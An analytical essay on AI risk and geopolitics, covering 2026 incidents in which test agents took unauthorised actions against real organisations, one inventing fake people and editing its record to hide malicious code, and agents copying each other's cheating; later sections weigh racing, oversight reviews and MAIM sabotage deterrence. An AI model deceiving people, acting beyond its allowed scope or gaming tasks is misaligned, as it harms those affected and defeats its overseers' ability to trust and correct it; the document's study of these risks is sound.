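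The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, so none of them had to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer rejected the code.

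AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Some agents had been misled into believing that their task had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI considers the behaviour potentially deceptive, although it can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic's finding that its models had not concealed anything did not cover this incident.

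The cases at Google and Meta are less well documented. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during an exercise in which the fictional target shared a real company's name. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. The testing firm Irregular, which ran the exercise, said the AI companies had been told in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents publicly in September. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Both companies publicly blamed the break-ins on faults in testing, much as Anthropic had done before it examined its own cases more closely.

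In every case, people could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening. These cases were probably deviations, the mildest category on the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues. Delays in noticing would be much more dangerous in a recursion. If agents worked 100 times as fast as humans, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, each copy would do about 15 years of human work in the eight weeks between the first signs at OpenAI and the alert that exposed the attack.

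### How cheating spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents may have cheated because they copied one another, or because many of them faced impossible tasks. There is evidence for both. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that its models had never solved. METR found that agents that discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly, and that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing agents that work alone with agents that see a teammate cheat.

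If agents rarely cheated alone but often copied a teammate who got away with it, a developer who tested them one at a time could conclude that they were honest. The problem gets worse in large groups, because it takes only one agent to start the cheating. If one agent in a thousand would cheat without an example to follow, a group of 1,200, about as many as used the message board, would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one such agent. The 10,000 copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a recursion would contain about ten.

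Cheating on a task is much less serious than resisting human control, and more dangerous behaviour might not spread as easily. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some of it can still spread, since some agents joined in even though they recognised the attack as wrong. Other agents refused, so the spread isn't automatic.

### How close AI research is to full automation

A recursion requires AI to do all of AI research, which it can't do yet. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage is arguably already visible, because coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering.

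Automating many separate tasks is still far from automating research, because research projects consist of many tasks that depend on one another. If a project needs five tasks in a row and an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each one, it would complete the whole project unaided only about 3% of the time. In practice, agents can retry and people can step in when they get stuck, but in a recursion people would no longer step in. Progress could also come suddenly, because an agent with a 90% chance of finishing each task would complete the project 59% of the time.

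METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company's private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. A company and an outside reviewer with access to much of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a warning line had been crossed. METR's view doesn't mean that a recursion had begun. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, for example, suggest that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September.

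### When AI might replace human researchers

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when full automation will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is among those expecting it soonest. In its scenario "AI 2027", AI takes over AI research during 2027.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that full automation was probably decades away.

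The two forecasts describe slightly different events. An AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be unable to do many other jobs, and the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe could delay the move from research to those jobs. The forecasters also have much the same evidence, and none has seen AI research become fully automated. Much of their disagreement is about whether progress will stay fast once AI has taken over the easier parts of research.

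Rendall and colleagues note that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years, and many people now expect it within a decade. If Erdil's forecast is right, governments have much more time to prepare than if "AI 2027" is right.

### Why the risk was low in mid-2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. The company argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely, partly because the models probably couldn't do much harm in secret and partly because its training and monitoring would prevent or catch most problems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low,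 but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. Some material that Anthropic kept out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

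Their reasoning implies that the risk could rise even if no company became more careless. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whether or not anyone understands its aims, but that protection disappears as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

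It's hard to predict from the 2026 incidents how a superintelligence would behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misunderstood their own test, got in each other's way and left a detailed record of their plans. A much more capable system might understand its instructions better and never start such an attack, or it might start one and avoid the mistakes that allowed people to discover this one. Engineers contained this incident in a few days, but that doesn't establish whether they could contain a larger one.

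One investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Companies can't count on their own tests to provide another warning. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low in July, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

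## Why a state might want superintelligence delayed

A government would threaten a rival's AI project only if it feared superintelligence more than the consequences of the threat. The main argument for such a fear is that a rival that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it can dominate every other state, while one that loses control puts everyone in danger, including countries that had nothing to do with the project. Other states therefore have reason to want the project stopped.

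Ministers who disagree about whether a superintelligence would obey its makers could still agree to oppose a rival's project. Those who think it would obey should fear what the rival would do with it, and those who think it wouldn't should fear the superintelligence itself.

A government that fears only domination by a rival wants to delay the rival's project and finish its own as soon as possible, while one that fears losing control of superintelligence has reason to delay every project, including its own. States therefore have reason to want a general delay only if their leaders take loss of control seriously, or if they expect rivals to attack any project that gets too close to superintelligence.

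### What the argument assumes

Fear of domination makes most sense if AI improves very quickly. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a paper on the dangers of racing, that an advantage is always relative. If AI made armies stronger only gradually, other states could build their own systems and roughly keep up, or could see that they were losing and interfere in time. Slow progress offers less protection against loss of control, since people can become dependent on AI over decades.

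The argument also depends on superintelligence giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to make nuclear retaliation ineffective. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it wouldn't accept losing a major city to do so. A superintelligence that only improved a state's chances in battle would not remove this deterrent.

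Finally, leaders have to believe all this. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But leaders can also fear an advantage that is technically impossible. Patell and Guest (2026) make this point about American projects in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. A company's project could therefore frighten a foreign government even if the company's own government had little to do with it.

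### The case for racing

Many people who accept that superintelligence would be decisive conclude that their country should build it first. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the military reasoning the same year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined millions or billions of mouse-sized drones crossing enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He wrote that "it would simply be no contest" against a state without superintelligence. If he is right, the country that comes second would lose its ability to retaliate and depend on the winner's goodwill.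 He feared that a dictatorship could use such power to make its rule permanent.

Supporters of racing can also take loss of control seriously. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it for safety work. A project two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, could stop for a year of testing and still finish first. With such a lead, Washington could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for a cautious country to build it before a reckless one does. Some critics accept part of this argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) attacks the idea of an AI race but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

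In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out further arguments for it. One is that AI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Another is that safety researchers may need advanced models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down could also slow safety research. A third is that if AI starts to accelerate its own development, a small lead could soon become a large one, so a country that waited for proof might wait too long. In Perry World House's 2025 essay collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between rivals more stable.

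### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who want to race to superintelligence, and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, then China and Russia have as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear theirs. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. That would be extremely risky, but a government might prefer it to permanent subjection.

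Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger and find a problem with each. If its rivals hadn't realised what superintelligence could do, they wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to hurry. If it tried to keep the project secret, rivals could notice the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. If its rivals held back because they expected to win, the race would be very close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

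A serious problem with Aschenbrenner's plan is that a lead long enough for a year of safety work is also long enough to make rivals consider an attack. Spying doesn't solve this, because stealing the leader's models shrinks the lead, and rivals who can't steal them have more reason to use force.

If superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because the system could overpower every army. Such a system would probably have to come from a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match a slow improvement, and a sudden leap leaves less time to develop safeguards. Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely than someone who doesn't, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

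Winning the race to superintelligence could also destroy the political system that the race was supposed to protect. The company, official or agency in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. This should worry voters and legislators, but it may not deter the few people who expect to be in charge.

The critique works best against someone who expects a sudden and overwhelming victory. It applies little to a government that wants faster AI development for economic growth or better air defences, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to rule the world, or was very confident that it could control a superintelligence, might still race.

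### How a race could lead to war

Besides defeat and loss of control, Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead to war, either through a deliberate strike on a rival's project or unintentionally.

Measuring a rival's AI is much harder than counting its missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both conclude that they would win a war. One of them might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. A state that feared a surprise attack on its nuclear forces might also let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating retaliation is a precedent. A race would also raise the stakes of the dispute over Taiwan, which could already lead to war, because China claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

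Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack deliberately. Superintelligence is still theoretical, a cyberattack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. If they are right, fear may not produce an early delay, because governments may become frightened enough to act only when very little time remains.

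### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

Racing also makes it harder to do the safety work that a lead is supposed to make possible. Suppose a race makes AI develop twice as fast. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models, so they learn less from it. They may also have less help, because a government in a race would want most of its people and AI systems working on capabilities. Researchers might still make more progress on safety per year than they would without a race, as the racers say, but they would have made less by the time AI reached any given level of capability.

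Much of this research consists of tests that warn developers when a model has become too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such a warning is useful only to a developer who can stop development. In a close race, a developer might continue despite the warning.

Some of the necessary work is political rather than technical. States would have to negotiate an agreement that persuades the loser of a race not to start a war, and the public would have to debate laws that stop people from gradually handing power to machines. AI could help with both, but it can't make legislatures and rival governments trust each other by a deadline. Secrecy during a race would also leave the public with less information for that debate.

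These arguments don't show that a country should refrain from racing if its rival is certain to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that question open because they think that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so too. They didn't believe a real race to AGI was under way in 2025. Rendall and colleagues took a similar view of China in October 2026, although they warned that American talk of a race could provoke one.

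### Would the winner really dominate?

The case for racing depends on the leading state gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals, and it may not gain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily defeat a rival at level 15 but still be unable to defeat one at level 29. Supporters of racing tend to assume that reaching some level lets a state defeat everyone below it, but in this example victory depends on the size of the gap, and a large gap is hard to open.

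Copying an AI model is usually cheaper than inventing one. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, or steal the better model. A common framework grades the security of AI companies from 1 to 5, and only a company with the top grade could keep out the most capable state hackers. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most observers in 2025 put the companies at 2 or 3. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before anyone could copy the leader, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no government would have the advantage if control were lost.

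Military power also depends on much more than AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories, because modern armies adapt to what their enemies do. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and complains that talk of a race leaves out factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States and China might each gain or lose power as AGI emerges. This question is more useful than asking who will finish first, because a country could build the best model and still lose influence.

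A decisive advantage may still be possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call for only a modest reduction in the expected benefits of winning, and Aschenbrenner could reply that the robot factories he envisions would solve the manufacturing problem. But if leaders doubt that AGI would bring easy victories, they have less reason to race for it and also less reason to attack a rival's project. Their main remaining reason to want delay would be loss of control, the danger that governments are most likely to dismiss as science fiction.

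### Why rivals might accept a terrible risk

In the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning that they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a sane government might accept such a risk.

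Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which could lead to human extinction. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, because building lowers the chance of such an outcome from 20% to 10%.

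The calculation looks different to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of losing control, waiting would leave only a 2% chance of loss of control (10% of 20%). A government that builds to avoid being dominated therefore makes loss of control five times as likely. China could reason the same way. If three countries each made one attempt with an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%.

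Compton, who set the three-in-a-million limit for the first atomic test, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". A 10% risk of human extinction is more than 30,000 times his limit. But Compton never had to choose between his limit and losing the war, and leaders under pressure have accepted much higher risks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Few people expected that war to kill everyone, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a double-digit risk of catastrophe doesn't automatically make leaders back down.

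In the same example, if the United States could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, waiting would become the safer choice even for a government that cared only about itself. It could do that through sabotage, or through reassurance and agreement, which carry less risk of starting a war.

### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest propose that the United States could show that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They call this restraint, although it wouldn't require the United States to build AI more slowly. It is meant to make rivals less likely to start a war, but it might also encourage delay, because a rival that no longer feared domination would have less reason to rush.

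It is hard to make the promise hold once the country is strong enough to break it without being punished. Voters may not mind if their president breaks a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments may no longer be able to retaliate. The leaders who made the promise may also have left office, or power may have changed them. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over the use of force, but doubt that any single measure would be enough.

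Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much either. An aggressive country would gain even more than a peaceful one by keeping its rivals calm until it was ready, so it would spend the money too. A promise is more convincing if the country making it would lose something valuable by breaking it. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But a country that expected to rule the world might be willing to lose the chips, or might take them back by force.

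Building AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack would be a stronger guarantee. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and foreign governments would also have to be sure that there was no secret model without the restriction. Patell and Guest admit that a credible promise would be very hard to make if everyone knew that the United States alone was about to gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful about a realistic case in which rivals are unsure whether such power is possible and whether America would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to persuade rivals to wait rather than go to war.

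Another approach is to make states less afraid of coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the research organisation RAND, recommend a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to rush. But neither this strategy nor a promise of restraint protects anyone from a project that accidentally loses control of a superintelligence.

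### An agreed moratorium

A moratorium on superintelligence would deal with both domination and loss of control, because nobody would build the system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could drive countries towards one. Katzke and Futerman argue that if racing is as dangerous as they think, each country would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

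That trust requires ways for states to verify that a rival is keeping to the agreement. Arms control often fails here because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating can also see military secrets. The problem is especially bad for AI in general, since armies and businesses use similar systems for all kinds of work. But Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to police. Satellites could spot the enormous data centres it requires, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI. States would also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, because a country that expected a race to end in disaster would tolerate some doubt.

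This may be too optimistic. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell ordinary AI services, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show which purpose it serves. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on counting large data centres would then fail to cover the projects it was meant to prevent. It could still delay superintelligence by several years, but governments would need to tighten the limits as algorithms improved, affecting more ordinary computing each time.

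A moratorium also needs a way to deal with cheating. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of a conflict may be enough to deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states would need very strong enforcement, perhaps starting with severe economic sanctions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, even at the risk of war. Such a strike would look much like sabotage, except that the members of the agreement would have settled beforehand what was forbidden and what would happen to violators.

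## How threats of sabotage are supposed to delay superintelligence

A moratorium on superintelligence requires governments that trust each other, or inspections good enough to replace trust. The United States and China have little of either. Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage could provide some of the same delay in the meantime. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and hope it would last until states could build something more reliable.

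Hendrycks restated the argument in September 2025 with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics and is more explicit about how threats would cause delay. Khoja thinks it may make the case for deterrence better than the original paper. The proposal doesn't appear to have been revised in 2026.

### The basic mechanism

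Suppose China learns that an American company plans to let thousands of AI systems carry out its AI research without human direction. Chinese officials expect to be worse off whether the company succeeds or loses control, so they prepare to sabotage the project. American officials know that China is watching and could do serious damage, so they expect the project to fail and stop the company from starting it. Chinese companies are in the same position because American agencies watch them too. As a result, neither country starts such a project or has to sabotage the other's.

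Deterrence by sabotage works only if each government can see what the other is doing and disable it, and both know this. If the Americans doubted that China would act, they might go ahead, and China would have to choose between carrying out the sabotage and letting them finish. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025), the threat alone could deter a dangerous project, but the project's owner has to believe it.

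The threat works mainly by denial, which means making the project unlikely to succeed. If a project has a 50% chance of producing a superintelligence without interference, and rivals would stop it nine times out of ten, its chance falls to 5%, and its owner will probably spend many billions of dollars for nothing. A government that would go ahead with a 50% chance of success might not do so with a 5% chance, especially if it could use the same chips to make money.

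Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage specifically to deter an intelligence recursion, which they consider the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead and also a plausible way to lose control. Companies could still use AI to help human researchers, and countries could still compete. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggested robotics, AI chips and drones as safer areas for that competition.

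A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project even if it has little for the rival to sabotage in return. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry but could still threaten an American project. Mutual vulnerability matters more between the United States and China, since each would probably find it easier to hold back if the other's projects were equally exposed.

### A prediction and a recommendation

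MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and advice about what they should do. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will want to sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and they deny that they are advocating attacks. They advise states to recognise this and make the resulting standoff less dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, similarly separates the claim that the standoff emerges naturally from the claim that it requires maintenance in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

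"Superintelligence Strategy" is inconsistent about whether the standoff already exists. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the summary, the world is "already approaching" the standoff, and in an answer to a common question, it only "may soon exist". Hendrycks was more cautious still in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. He said he was describing where the world "might be at later", and he didn't think Chinese officials were aware of the idea in March 2025.

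AI projects were certainly vulnerable to sabotage in 2025, but deterrence also requires governments to be ready to attack and to know this about each other, which was still a prediction. Companies were not behaving as though they expected sabotage, either. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that most of the leading ones were planning for a recursion. More than a year later, the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). This suggests that the threat had not yet changed companies' plans, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because companies may talk about a recursion long before they can start one.

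### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions that a state could take against a rival's project:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers secretly make it fail or perform badly.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The state visibly disrupts the project's computers or the systems that support them.
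4. **Strikes on data centres.** The state destroys equipment by physical force.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that states will stay near the bottom of the escalation ladder, and think that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview. He therefore wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign projects and disabling them by cyberattack. A government whose only effective weapon is a missile would have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing.

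Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states respond to a dangerous project with gradually stronger measures, which would also show their concern and their willingness to go further. If a rival ignored the early measures, refused to negotiate and fortified its project, the other states would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered anything drastic.

Covert sabotage doesn't work very well as a warning, because engineers whose training run fails for no visible reason may blame a bug. The sabotage would then delay the project without warning its owner. A state that wants to send a warning has to give up some secrecy, perhaps by privately admitting responsibility.

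### Why large projects are hard to shield

A government could try to protect its project well enough to ignore the threats. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take too long and cost too much. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Engineers would also have to find a way to remove enormous amounts of heat, and would struggle to replace the chips when better ones came out.

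Building a data center under rock doesn't protect it from hackers or disloyal employees. In an interview, Hendrycks argued that a foreign government could put pressure on researchers through their families at home. Companies couldn't dismiss everyone exposed to such pressure without losing much of their workforce. He expects that security strong enough to resist a superpower would take many years to build and would make the companies less competitive.

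Even a perfectly guarded data centre would need chips and electricity from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A state could therefore delay a project without attacking its data centre, but it would have to act early, because a project that already had its chips could continue for some time.

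These arguments are convincing for the enormous AI projects of 2025, but less so if better algorithms allow recursive self-improvement to run on few enough computers to bury cheaply.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but argue that any race to superintelligence creates the same danger, even without their proposal. Both they and the original paper recommend several ways to reduce the danger.

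One way to reduce the risk of sabotage leading to war is to make sure that both sides understand the escalation ladder, the series of increasingly severe actions each might take. A government that discovers a cyberattack on its largest data centre might mistake it for the start of a general war. If it already knows that its rival treats such attacks as a limited response to an intelligence recursion, it is less likely to retaliate with far more force. Hendrycks and Khoja also want continuing talks about red lines, though they think some ambiguity can be useful.

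Another is to build data centres away from cities. Hendrycks compares this to city avoidance in nuclear strategy, which means aiming weapons at military bases instead of cities. A data centre that shares a power plant with a city is a dangerous target, because cutting its power would also cut off the city's residents. He wants to keep AI malfunction from becoming "mutually assured human destruction".

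Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to protect their largest projects too well. Heavy fortification could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and a rival might attack before the defences were ready. Missile defences cause a similar worry between nuclear powers. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, so companies would need security that stops these groups but leaves a superpower able to interfere. This may be hard to achieve, because many precautions work against both.

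States would also need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. The same chips can run a chatbot or an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, and an attacker who can't tell the difference might disable a service that millions of people use. Inspections would help, but governments are reluctant to reveal secrets to foreigners. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting, examining the code at a data centre and reporting only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, which is difficult because nobody can reliably check what an AI model has learned.

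Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would presumably let more than one country shut down a project, but they give no design. Even one government might struggle to shut down a project on its own territory. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power on the site. A switch built into the chips might avoid that problem, but each country would worry that the other could use it whenever it chose.

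A government can, on its own, build AI data centers in remote areas or leave a project unfortified. Inspections and shared off switches would reassure rivals most, but they require an agreement between states, so they are the least likely to exist early in the standoff.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told his interviewer that he used the acronym MAIM largely to allude to mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence, however, rests on retaliation, so each side protects its weapons and leaves its cities exposed. Under MAIM, the dangerous projects themselves have to stay exposed so that rivals can disable them in time.

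Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics shouldn't hold MAIM to the conditions for nuclear deterrence. A state doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike if it acts before its rival has a superintelligence to strike with. It also doesn't matter much whether anyone can identify the saboteur, because sabotage disables a project even if its owner never learns who did it. Identification matters more in nuclear deterrence because a state has to know whom to retaliate against.

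Hendrycks and Khoja describe such sabotage as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definition it is prevention. But they expect powerful states to see a rival with sole control of a superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and they think a bid for such control could count as an act of war. They also expect international norms to change as more governments share this view. Until then, a state that sabotaged a rival would have trouble persuading others that it had acted in self-defence.

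A nuclear war would mean that nuclear deterrence had failed catastrophically. MAIM could still achieve some of its purpose if states occasionally carried out their threats, because sabotage would delay a project that the threat had failed to deter.

The disadvantage is that states might use sabotage quite often, and any use could escalate. If each act had a 2% chance of starting a war, 20 acts would have about a 33% chance of doing so. Hendrycks points out that great powers could destroy each other's electricity grids but have so far refrained. He says this is partly because the victim would probably do the same in return. Such deterrence by retaliation could also discourage a state from sabotaging a data centre.

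### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. It depends on dangerous projects being large, visible and poorly protected, and any of these conditions could change. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

They think threats could help to bring about that change. A wary government won't accept a rival's promise to stop unless it can detect cheating and respond, and the ability to sabotage gives it a way to respond. The rival has a reason to allow inspections, because they could prevent a mistaken attack on a harmless project. States might then rely less on spies and more on declared limits, chips that report their location, and visits to data centres. On this view, the standoff could lead to a moratorium like the one Katzke and Futerman favour.

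The threats could also make inspections harder to arrange, since a government might suspect that inspectors were choosing targets. The technology for verifying an agreement isn't ready either. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that RAND has urged the United States to build it, as part of a strategy meant to keep the country's options open. Governments would need this technology whether they reached an agreement through threats or through ordinary diplomacy.

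In the last stage, several countries would supervise a slow recursion. Hendrycks said in the interview that states might tolerate a recursion under "more agreeable conditions", such as a clear plan for sharing the benefits, but only much later. Shared supervision would reduce the fear of domination, because no single state would own the result. The slower pace is meant to reduce the danger of losing control. If each new generation of AI took a year instead of five weeks, people would have much longer to examine it and decide whether to continue.

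This outcome still depends on solving the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence. A group of governments could lose control of one just as completely as a single company could, and shared ownership might make it harder for the governments to agree to stop.

### From threats to lower risk

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue for some of the steps between a threat and a lower risk of losing control, and assume others:

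| Step | Support from the authors |
|---|---|
| Rivals notice a project nearing a recursion | Argued for large projects with weak security |
| Rivals can disable it | Argued in the most detail |
| Rivals are willing to disable it | Argued, but mainly a prediction |
| The project's government believes this and holds back | Partly assumed |
| Holding back delays superintelligence | Assumes that other research is much slower |
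| The delay lowers the risk of losing control | Mostly assumed |

Spies could probably find a large AI project, but they might not be able to tell when its research had become fully autonomous. CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event. If people withdraw from the research gradually, there may be no single day on which AI starts doing it alone.

On whether states would be willing to sabotage AI projects, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, because that is their job. This is a good reason to expect governments to have plans for sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect a president to approve one. In August 2026, CNAS urged American policymakers to rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI project, so it evidently didn't regard approval as settled.

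A government that believes the threat must also restrain its own companies, which Hendrycks doesn't expect to halt voluntarily. In *Refining MAIM*, critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat limits on domestic AI development as part of the proposal, but they doubt that the threats would be clear or credible enough to work. A foreign threat might give a president a reason to impose such limits, but it might also help companies argue that the country needs stronger defences.

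Delay is possible even if the government refuses to hold back. Successful sabotage would slow the project, and so would protecting it, because that would leave less money and fewer engineers for research. Hendrycks and Khoja give this as a reason MAIM could be useful against a rival determined to race.

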